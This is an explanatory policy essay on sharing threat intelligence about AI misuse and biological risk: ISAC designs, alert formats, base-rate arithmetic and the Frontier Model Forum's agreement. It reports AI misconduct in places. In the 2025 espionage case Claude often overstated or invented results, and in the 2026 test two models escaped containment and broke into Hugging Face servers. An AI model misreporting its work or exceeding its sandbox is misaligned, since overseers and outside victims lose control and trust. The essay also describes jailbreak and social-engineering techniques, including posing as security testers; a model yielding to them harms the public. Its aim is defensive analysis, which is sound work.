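# Sharing threat intelligence about AI misuse and biological risk

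## What threat-intelligence sharing is, and the case for applying it to AI misuse and biology

In threat-intelligence sharing, organisations that may face the same adversary exchange what they know about hostile activity. For example, a bank might tell other banks which accounts a fraudster used so that they can check their own systems before he reaches them. American companies in banking, telecommunications and electric power set up standing bodies to share such information around the year 2000, mostly to defend against computer attacks. Since 2018, researchers, legislators and companies have proposed similar sharing for artificial intelligence (AI). For biological risks, the exchange would have to include organisations other than AI companies. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the safeguards on AI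 models and the oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points, and argues that no single measure is enough.

An invented case shows the problem. A man opens an account with an AI service and asks for help altering a pathogen. The model refuses, and a reviewer files the exchange as an anomalous request, meaning one unusual enough to deserve a look, whether or not it is malicious. Because the man could be a microbiology student, the reviewer closes the file. Two days later he puts a similar question to a second company's model, which answers the harmless half and declines the rest. That company's filter scores the conversation just below the threshold for human review. The week after, a DNA supplier receives an order from a new customer whose laboratory has no website. Part of the order faintly resembles a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA that a supplier must review because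 it could contribute to harm. The supplier checks the sequence and the customer before shipping, as the *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published in the biotechnology magazine GEN, would require of all suppliers. But small new laboratories are common, and the customer gives a plausible answer to the supplier's email.

None of the companies has made a mistake. Each has seen one ambiguous event, and only a payment card links the three. An indicator is a piece of data, such as that card number, that another organisation can match against its own records. An alert is a notice of a suspected threat, with the evidence and the limits on its use. The first company could have sent the card number to the others in an alert.

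### Where the model comes from

The usual proposal for carrying such alerts is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that collects threat information from organisations in one sector, analyses it and sends it back to them. The idea goes back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), in which President Bill Clinton told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power, banking, water and telecommunications, to create a centre. He left the design to industry. The centre would gather reports from companies, remove whatever would expose the source, and pass the result to other companies and to a new government centre at the FBI. It would also relay warnings from the FBI to companies.

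The directive offered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a partial model. Like that agency, an ISAC would have technical expertise, keep baseline statistics and build a library of past cases. It would not regulate anyone or do police work. That would appeal to companies, which could report a break-in without going to a body that might punish them. The directive also ordered studies of the obstacles, and an AI company could raise much the same ones today. They were liability for companies that took part, laws that hindered sharing, trade secrets, and "apparently innocuous information that, in the aggregate, it is unwise to disclose".

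Clinton's text described a single centre, but industry built one for each sector. The telecommunications ISAC dates from early 2000, when an existing coordinating centre took on the role, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications. Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) reported that nineteen technology companies had formed another, following those for banking and finance, telecommunications and electric power. The typical ISAC is now a nonprofit with a round-the-clock warning desk, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The council adds that many ISACs get useful information out faster than government does, though this is the centres' own account.

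The ISAO Standards Organization's *Introduction to ISAO* (2016) points out, however, that most organisations belong to no critical infrastructure sector. They therefore had no ISAC to join, so President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) encouraged a looser type of body, the information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO). Its members may share a sector, a region, an emerging threat or any other affinity. They may be public or private, and the ISAO may operate for profit. *Frequently Asked Questions About Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations (ISAOs)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats an ISAC as a sector-based ISAO. On that basis, an exchange between AI developers and DNA suppliers would be an ISAO but not an ISAC, because it would cross sectors. Proposals for AI nearly always use the older term, "ISAC".

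### One alert through two designs

If the reviewer at the first AI company decides to warn others through an ISAC, the warning goes to a central hub. The reviewer records the general nature of the request, the date, the card number and how confident the company is. An analyst at the hub checks that the alert makes sense, removes the company's name and anything else the recipients don't need, searches for related alerts, finds none, and sends it to the members. Two days later the man opens his account with the second AI company, whose software flags the card. That company reports back to the hub. With two reports on one person, the analyst sends a stronger alert, this time to the DNA suppliers as well. When the order comes in, the supplier holds it and asks harder questions.

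In a federated network, members keep their own data instead of putting it in a central file, and share only queries, matches or computed results. The card number stays on the first company's servers, and its software issues a standing query, in protected form, that tests whether any other member holds the same card. Most members have no match. When the second AI company opens the man's account, the query produces a match, and those two companies learn of it. When the DNA supplier takes the order, the query produces another match. People at the three companies then discuss what each of them saw, under rules they agreed in advance.

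Unlike a federated network, a hub has an analyst who reads every alert and may notice that several oddly similar requests belong together, even when no card or address matches. But the hub also stores suspicions about named people, many of them perhaps innocent, in one place where a thief could steal them or a court could order their disclosure. A federated network avoids this central store, but it finds only what somebody thought to query.

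The protected query uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that Brundage, Avin and colleagues discussed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input private, as when a group learns the outcome of a vote and nobody learns how anyone else voted. They mentioned flagging suspicious web activity, without anyone having to collect the underlying data, as one possible use. They also warned that in many cases the method multiplied the computing overhead by several orders of magnitude. At the time, this left it best suited to simple calculations, and matching a card number against a list is among the simplest.

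The two designs can also be combined. A federated network may still use a trusted third party, neither sender nor recipient, to run the matching or confirm who is a member. A hub can store its indicators in scrambled form.

### Labels and formats

Either design needs a way to say how far an alert may travel. In cybersecurity the Traffic Light Protocol does this job. A UK government centre created it in 1999, according to SecurityWeek, and an international association of incident response teams called FIRST launched the second version in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels:

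- RED information stays with the individuals who received it.
- AMBER may go to those who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among the clients it protects. A stricter variant, AMBER+STRICT, keeps it inside the organisation.
- GREEN may circulate within a community but not through public channels.
- CLEAR carries no limit.

Anyone who wants to share an alert more widely than its label allows must get the source's explicit permission. The labels cover only onward sharing, so the sender has to attach any restrictions on use separately. For example, a use restriction might allow a supplier to review an order in response to an alert but not to reject the customer on that basis alone.

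The standards body OASIS publishes two standards for sharing threat intelligence between machines. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a language and file format for the intelligence, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol for sending it over an ordinary encrypted web connection. A member's software can read a STIX alert directly, so nobody has to retype it. Both standards began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS members approved version 2.1 of each in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). STIX's vocabulary was designed for computer attacks, so describing a prompt pattern or a DNA order would probably require adding to it, which version 2.1 allows through extensions.

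### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people who write about AI incidents often conflate. The Forum is an industry body of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share some safety information with one another.

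One event can involve incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. Suppose a developer discovers that forty accounts have used a jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, to get biological advice from its newest model. The developer leads the incident response, working under time pressure to contain the damage and recover. Its security team suspends the accounts, repairs the filter, saves the logs and perhaps calls in outside forensic specialists. Meanwhile, its lawyers work out whether the event meets a legal definition, and if it does, the company notifies the designated authority within the time allowed. Incident reporting of this kind goes only from the company to the authority, usually because a law requires it, and supports oversight. The company may also describe the jailbreak to other developers so that they can test their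 own models, and one of them may later share a finding in return. This information sharing continues whether or not there has been an incident, and it depends on participants trusting each other.

The man with the payment card would probably never appear in an incident report, because no safeguard obviously failed and no single company saw harm. The Forum wants anomalies and near misses like his to be shared voluntarily, arguing that a broad duty to report would bury serious cases under trivial ones. It also warns that voluntary exchanges with vague mandates can overload their members with alerts that lack context or don't bear on any decision, and that companies will share less through an exchange if taking part can trigger a duty to report. These arguments are plausible, but the Forum's member companies would have to do the reporting, which gives them a reason to oppose a broad duty.

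### How the idea reached AI

Brundage and colleagues brought ISACs into the discussion of AI in 2018. They asked whether developers might share hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, only with organisations that met certain security criteria, possibly with inspections by a third party. They used ISACs and ISAOs as a rough analogy from cybersecurity, but left open what those bodies had achieved and which parts of the model would carry over to AI. They did not discuss customers who move from one AI service to another.

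Six years later, a bipartisan Senate group that included Chuck Schumer moved the idea closer to its present form in a roadmap for AI. The group only asked Senate committees to explore whether an AI-focused ISAC was needed. The ISAC would have a very wide remit, linking commercial AI companies with the federal government and helping to monitor AI risks.

The proposals of 2026 are firmer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and lists an AI-specific ISAC as one way to organise it. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is mainly about tampering with AI models, calls on the Department of Homeland Security to set one up for frontier AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies, but does not list DNA suppliers as members. It criticises the US government's planned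 AI-ISAC because it would serve the infrastructure sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that build it.

### The argument in five premises

Behind these proposals stands a common argument, though its advocates seldom spell out every step. It has five premises.

The first premise is that people who intend harm try several services. If one AI model refuses them, they will turn to another, and if they need both advice and materials, they must deal with different kinds of company. DNA suppliers face a similar problem with split orders, in which a customer divides an order for a concerning sequence among several suppliers so that none sees the whole sequence.

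The second premise is that each company can see only part of the attempt, because its records cover only its own accounts and orders. *AI Security Priorities* says that defenders likewise now learn about attack patterns and failures in isolation, and pass the lessons on inconsistently or not at all.

The third premise is that signals reveal more when combined than when viewed separately. In the invented case, the signals were a closed file, a score just under a threshold and a doubt about a laboratory. *AI Integrity* relies on this premise when it argues that each developer in an exchange would learn of attack patterns that others had observed.

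The fourth premise is that recipients can act in time. The alert has to arrive before the parcel leaves, and the person who receives it needs the authority to hold the order and enough detail to justify doing so. For cyber threats, Obama's 2015 executive order set the standard at "as close to real time as possible".

The fifth premise is that the gain from sharing exceeds the harm to firms and innocent users. A company that shares may reveal trade secrets or face a lawsuit. A student who asked a clumsy question may end up on record at several companies. The 2015 order required any sharing under it to protect privacy, civil liberties and business confidentiality.

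If all five hold, the AI developers, DNA suppliers, research institutions and governments that each have evidence of part of such an attempt should exchange alerts about it. The argument depends on all five. For example, if people with bad intentions stayed with a single service, there would be no information to combine, and if an alert reached the supplier a day after the order shipped, it would be too late to stop the shipment and would mainly be useful to the police.

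## What an alert contains and how much it proves

An alert's contents affect whether the recipient can act in time and whether it should act at all. Companies can warn one another about a technique, an actor, a behaviour or a capability. One alert may cover several of these, but recipients can do different things with each, and some stay useful longer than others.

### Techniques, actors, behaviours and capabilities

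A technique is a way of getting past safeguards, such as a jailbreak. A developer that receives one can test it on its own models and fix them if it works, without knowing who invented it. The exact wording becomes outdated quickly, because attackers replace whatever stops working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a rival laboratory that wanted to extract the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models. The laboratory sent more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different method, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The idea behind a jailbreak probably stays useful longer than any one wording, so a sender helps more by explaining the idea than by passing on a single example.

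An actor is the person or group behind the activity. A recipient can find an actor only through indicators such as an account identifier, a payment card or a network address. If it finds a match, it can review the account, suspend it or hold an order. These indicators may be useful for only days. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave covert access to Claude to virologists in countries where the company offers no service. The operators returned within days, and within weeks they were using subscriptions under new identities. By then the old account names would have been useless, though a payment detail might have stayed useful for longer if the operators reused it.

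A behaviour is a pattern of anomalous requests. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists unusual query patterns, abuse of a model's programming interface and coordinated attempts to extract its abilities as examples. A recipient can search its logs for such a pattern. Behaviours stay useful for longer than account details because attackers can change accounts more easily than they can change how they work. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, and found that the most common methods changed little between the first half of the year and the second. However, honest users may behave in the same way.

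A capability finding is a result about what a model can do, such as carry out most of a computer intrusion by itself. Developers of similar models can test for the same ability and tighten their safeguards, but a DNA supplier can do little with the finding directly. The finding stays true of the tested model but soon stops being true of the field as a whole. Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, the company could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

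### From flag to withdrawal

An alert often begins with a classifier, a program that scores requests for signs of misuse. A flag means only that a request resembles the kind the classifier was built to catch. Anthropic's investigators also start from partners' tips and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. They then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was.

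Human review supplies the context that a classifier lacks. The investigation of the covert platform began when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the virus spread more easily or evade immunity. Such work might help vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's reviewers looked further partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. They found the platform, which served dozens of life scientists, only after this further review.

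Before a company sends an alert, it removes the personal data that recipients don't need. It would normally remove the customer's name and the full conversation, but it has to leave in an indicator for recipients to find the same person. What to remove also depends on the audience. In a case of fraudulent dating apps, Anthropic published the operators' web domains but sent the details relevant to the app stores directly to Apple and Google.

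The sender then rates the alert for severity (how bad the harm could be) and confidence (how likely the suspicion is to be right). A question about a pandemic pathogen from somebody who is probably a student has high severity and low confidence, a difference that a single score would hide. Guru and colleagues built a score from 0 to 100 that adds up points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the points rather than multiplying them so that one missing element would not bring the total to zero. For example, defenders would still want to know about an inexperienced user who produced a working attack tool by accident, even though he had no malicious intent. The score measures how worrying a case is, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of guilt.

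The sender releases an alert with a sharing label, any use restrictions and an expiry date. If the suspicion turns out to be mistaken, the sender withdraws the alert. The STIX format has a field for marking a record as revoked, but each recipient must still lift its hold or reopen the account, and tell anyone it passed the alert to that it was withdrawn. The person under suspicion may never learn about any of this, and their options for redress depend on who runs the exchange.

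The example alert below continues the invented case of the man with the payment card. The hub's analyst sends this stronger alert to DNA suppliers after the second AI company reports him.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | 0417, version 2. Replaces version 1, which went only to AI developers |
| Type | Actor, with a supporting behaviour |
| Source | Two AI developers, names withheld |
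| Dates seen | 3 March and 5 March |
| Summary | One customer asked two AI services for help altering a pathogen. The first model refused. The second answered the harmless half and declined the rest |
| Indicator | Payment card number, in protected form |
| Technique | None. Neither company saw a jailbreak |
| Severity | High |
| Confidence | Low, raised from very low |
| Grounds for confidence | Both reports rest on similar questions, and the second company had already received version 1 |
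| Innocent explanations | The customer may study or teach microbiology. Several people may share the card |
| Sharing label | AMBER+STRICT |
| Use restriction | Review any order paid for with this card. Do not refuse the customer on the basis of this alert alone |
| Expiry | 30 days, unless the hub renews it |
| Contact and withdrawal | The hub's duty analyst, who will notify all recipients of a withdrawal and ask them to confirm what they have undone |

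A sender in a hurry might leave out the grounds for confidence and the innocent explanations. A supplier would then see two reports about one man and might mistake them for independent confirmations.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a real alert, addressed to the public. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a tool that can carry out programming tasks by itself, to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

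The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They picked the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, Claude carried out several operations a second. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of the sustained activity. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified the authorities, industry partners and, where it thought this appropriate, the affected organisations. Anthropic publicly disclosed the operation on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

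The publication covers behaviour and capability in some detail, with a description of six phases of the attack and examples of how the work was divided. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. It also describes how Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. But Anthropic included no account identifiers, network addresses or file signatures. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in Britain, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the traces by which a victim can recognise an intrusion, and that outsiders could do little to check its claims. In his view, existing tools could already do what Anthropic described.

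Another AI developer could still have searched its logs for accounts that ran security tools faster than a human could for long periods. That search would also have found professional penetration testers, who use the same open-source tools to attack companies' systems at the companies' request. A company that feared it was among the thirty targets had nothing to compare with its own logs, and had to hope that Anthropic had already contacted it. Beaumont's criticism of the public document is fair, though Anthropic may have given its partners more in private.

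CNAS treats the case as an argument for sharing because Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the attack. The case supports the view that an AI developer can see things that governments and victims may miss. It is weaker evidence that companies would have caught the group sooner by combining signals, since Anthropic found the group without shared signals and could see only its use of Claude.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gave outsiders more details to match. For the dating apps, it listed domains and a proxy server's address, along with the month when Anthropic saw the address in use. The month matters because an innocent customer may later rent the same address. According to WDBO, the report also included snippets of malicious code and prompts.

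### A shared vocabulary for attacks on AI

Recipients also have to understand what a sender means. ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American nonprofit MITRE, gives attacks on AI systems standard names and numbers. Version 2026.07 groups them under sixteen tactics, or aims an attacker has at each stage, such as stealing data (MITRE, 2026). Fourteen of the tactics correspond to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of computer attacks. The other two cover gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it.

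ATLAS lists techniques under each tactic. Jailbreaking, for example, is AML.T0054 in PromptRiskDB's copy of the catalogue. If a developer includes this number in an alert, the recipient doesn't have to guess whether "bypass" and "prompt attack" mean the same thing. Each technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work, and "Realized", the top rating, means that attackers have used it in real incidents. The rating applies to the technique in general, so it doesn't strengthen the case against a particular suspect.

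MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE's latest project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also produced a first rapid-response report, a format for analysing new incidents quickly. The case studies include campaigns by three Chinese laboratories to copy Claude's abilities, which PromptRiskDB dates to February 2026. ATLAS supplies only part of the vocabulary that an exchange including DNA suppliers needs. It has a number for a jailbreak used to get biological advice, but its tactics concern AI systems and leave no obvious place to record the biology.

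ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that chains actions together by itself, although Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 actions they observed into the framework. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. A recipient who had only the list of techniques would have taken it for an ordinary group. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

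### How often a flag is right

The confidence rating matters because even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent users. Suppose an AI service has 50 million users, of whom 50 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. It therefore flags 45 malicious users and about 5,000 innocent ones, so only about 0.9% of the flagged users are malicious. The share is this low because innocent users outnumber malicious ones by a million to one.

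A second signal can improve matters greatly. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears among malicious users than among innocent ones. To combine it with the first flag, one works in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After the first flag, the odds that a user is malicious are 45 to 5,000, or 0.009. If an independent second detector with a likelihood ratio of 100 also flags the user, the odds rise to 0.9, which is a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%. For instance, the second detector might flag 90% of the malicious users on the list and 0.9% of the innocent ones, leaving about 40 malicious users and 45 innocent ones.

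This arithmetic is why signals are said to be more informative in combination. It holds only if an innocent user who sets off the first detector is no more likely than other innocent users to set off the second. Legitimate virologists would break that condition, because the questions that trigger one detector would tend to trigger the other. Suppose the second detector flags 20% of the innocent people on the first list and still catches 90% of the malicious ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.5, and the probability that a flagged person is malicious falls to about 4%, because the list now contains about 1,000 innocent people and the same 40 malicious ones.

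An exchange can also create false confirmation. If the second company examines a customer because the first warned about him, and then reports its own suspicion, the hub does not have two independent signals. The specimen record therefore shows that the second company had already received version 1.

### Why biology is harder

Real attempts at biological attack are rare, and nobody knows how many users of AI services intend one. If the invented service had five malicious users instead of 50, even the independent second signal would raise the probability to only about 8%.

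Expert users also resemble suspects. Anthropic examined thirty days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic already had reason to watch these institutions. Its five published biology cases stayed ambiguous after investigation, and it did not claim that the scientists intended harm. One scientist had used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides to search for painkillers, but it could also help someone design paralysing agents. Anthropic banned that account for evading its regional restrictions. If it had told a DNA supplier only that it had banned the customer after a biological investigation, the supplier would have misunderstood the reason for the ban.

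Signals unrelated to the science, such as a hidden location, can be weak evidence of misuse. A scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide his location to use Claude at all, whatever he is working on. Stated intent is also an unreliable guide. Anthropic argues that open malice often marks an unsophisticated actor, and cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher in that position could answer a supplier's questions honestly and still receive materials for the weapons programme.

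An alert that is right 4% of the time still has some value. In the invented example, it raises the chance that a user is malicious from one in a million to 4%, about a 40,000-fold increase. Responses to weaker alerts should be easier to reverse, so a supplier could reasonably delay an order for a day and telephone the laboratory. Refusing the customer would be much harder to defend, because about 25 innocent people would lose their orders for every malicious customer.

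Anthropic's own remedy is to check its users' identities using account and institutional information, and to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it trusts. Such checks could also make shared alerts more reliable. If companies removed flags on verified virologists before comparing the rest, the remaining signals would overlap less, though a verified scientist may still intend harm.

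### Whether anonymous alerts are enough

Alerts that identify nobody protect the many innocent people among the flagged, and they work for sharing techniques, behaviours and capability findings. MITRE runs an initiative that circulates anonymised AI incidents, so members can learn how an attack worked without learning who suffered it. Guru and colleagues anonymised all 832 accounts and could still report that using AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network was the behaviour that best marked out the riskiest actors. The 54 actors who did so had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. But no other company could use the published data to find any of the 832 among its own customers.

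A recipient can match an actor without a name, using an indicator such as a card number or a pseudonym for it. Private matching can keep the card number from companies that do not already hold it. But a company that finds a match can immediately look up the customer, so an actor alert can hide a person's identity from most recipients but not from the one that needs to act.

Even a correct match may point to the wrong person. One account Anthropic investigated turned out to be a reseller's relay used by more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. If Anthropic had shared the account's details as an indicator, the other customers would have come under suspicion too.

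Removing a scientist's name from an alert does not always make it anonymous. If only a few laboratories work on a particular virus, a colleague could guess from a description of the experiment whose it is. Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries, biological agents and research techniques from its published cases, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Without those details, an outside biologist has little basis for judging whether the suspicion was reasonable.

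## Sharing between AI developers

AI developers exchange some alerts about techniques, actors and capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In August 2026, a much larger group of technology companies proposed a different kind of exchange after AI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

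The founders of the Frontier Model Forum gave it the job of building secure channels for sharing information about AI risks between companies, governments and others. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), it began by making sure that researchers at other member firms knew about several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and the threat intelligence reports published by OpenAI. Meanwhile, it spent about a year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what information competitors could share. On 28 March 2025, it announced that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

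The agreement covers only information in three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. An alert might describe a suspected attacker, a method of attack or an indicator.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

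The category of threats covers only attacks on AI models. The man with the payment card did not attack a model, and neither AI company saw a jailbreak. Read literally, none of the three categories would cover an alert about him, although members may well interpret them more broadly in private.

The agreement also contains use restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns:

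| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems, compile indicators and profile attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including deliberate attacks on its own models |
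| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluation possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

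All of these uses concern safety or security. If Anthropic told OpenAI that a new model had become good at finding flaws in software, OpenAI would be allowed to build a test for the same ability, but not to use the information to make its own product more capable. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers cannot forget what they have read and some training methods can be used to make a model either safer or more capable.

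None of the nine uses involves warning outsiders. Only member firms receive the information, so a DNA supplier would not hear about a suspicious customer unless a developer contacted it separately.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical protections designed to keep exchanges confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Its announcement, progress update and brief do not explain how the protections work, who at each company can see an alert, or what happens to a member that breaks a use restriction.

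### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single example because a developer can run the whole collection against a new model before release and see which attacks still work.

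The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance on which dual-use prompts models should answer, along with sets of examples for testing them, in biology and cyber security. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve either honest or harmful work. The material could matter a good deal for the virologists in the previous section, whose questions resemble an attacker's. If six companies refuse roughly the same requests, a user refused by one model has less to gain by trying another. The Forum promised to say more about these resources later in 2026.

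By May the Frontier Model Forum was describing the first year as promising and crediting the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. These claims are the Forum's own, and it has not published the number of alerts, how long members took to act on them, or any outside assessment. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly recipients typically fixed their models. It is reasonable to keep the content of jailbreaks secret, but publishing a yearly count, the share that also worked on other members' models, or the median time to repair would help attackers very little.

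The February update set out plans to try sharing with companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers, and to open more channels to governments where needed. The Forum also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. At the end of June 2026, *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's standing page on the programme, listed nothing newer than the May brief, and there appear to be no later reports of a new participant.

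Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a joint body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information that the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) summarises in Hindi. The companies hope to have it running by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It would turn their public safety promises into practical standards, and they have not decided whether it should also test models. As described, it would not be used to share alerts.

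### Model copying, safety and commerce

The best-documented case of sharing through the Forum concerns the copying of AI models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The industry calls it adversarial distillation when an outsider violates a rival's terms of service by sending its model large numbers of queries and training a competing model on the replies.

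On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were using the Forum to share information to help them detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times reprint, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, said the companies had announced the plan, which overstates how public they had been.

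The companies had already complained separately. In February, OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract results from American models. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* notes that Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Sharing could help because a copier may reuse the same payment details, network addresses or style of query at several companies. An account that just looks busy to one company could look suspicious when compared with matching accounts at the others.

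The cooperation has a clear commercial motive, since most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a good copy can therefore undercut the original on price. American officials put the loss at billions of dollars in annual profit, though Bloomberg got this figure only from an anonymous source. Chinese state media interpreted the cooperation as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that American complaints about distillation came with arguments for export controls on AI chips.

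There is also a serious safety argument. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's director argued to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026). State-linked attackers could then use the stronger models that foreign rivals build. If a rival also releases the copy openly, any criminal can use it, and no company can refuse them or close their accounts. A company may spend months training its model to decline dangerous biological questions, but that does little to protect the public if a copy answers them.

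The sharing serves both the companies' commercial interests and public safety, but a threat can affect one without the other. Suppose a foreign company copied Claude and sold the copy with excellent safeguards to ordinary businesses. Anthropic would lose customers, though the public might be no less safe. Suppose instead that a paying user got dangerous biological advice from Claude. The public would be at risk, but Anthropic would lose no sales to a rival. The companies have a commercial reason to share information in the first case that they lack in the second. Bloomberg's report is therefore good evidence that close rivals can exchange information about attackers when each is losing money, but weaker evidence that they would do so as readily about a biological threat.

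The agreement's nine uses cover only safety and security, so companies could share information about copying under it only if they treated copying as a security matter, as Meserole did. He also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust law lets competitors share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, describes an example of the legal risk, a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind of colluding to slow AI development under the guise of safety.

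Sharing account details has limits even against copying, because a copier can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The people who asked the questions may then be ordinary customers, and the copier may have no account to match. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as elusive, while direct attacks may be simple enough to stop.

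### The Hugging Face breach and the SAFE proposal

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets during evaluations because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports both disclosures.

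Unlike the misuse discussed so far, these events involved no hostile customer, but they raise the same problem of companies learning from similar failures in isolation. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, whose agreement covers autonomous behaviour by models, but it is unclear whether either had used the Forum to warn other members.

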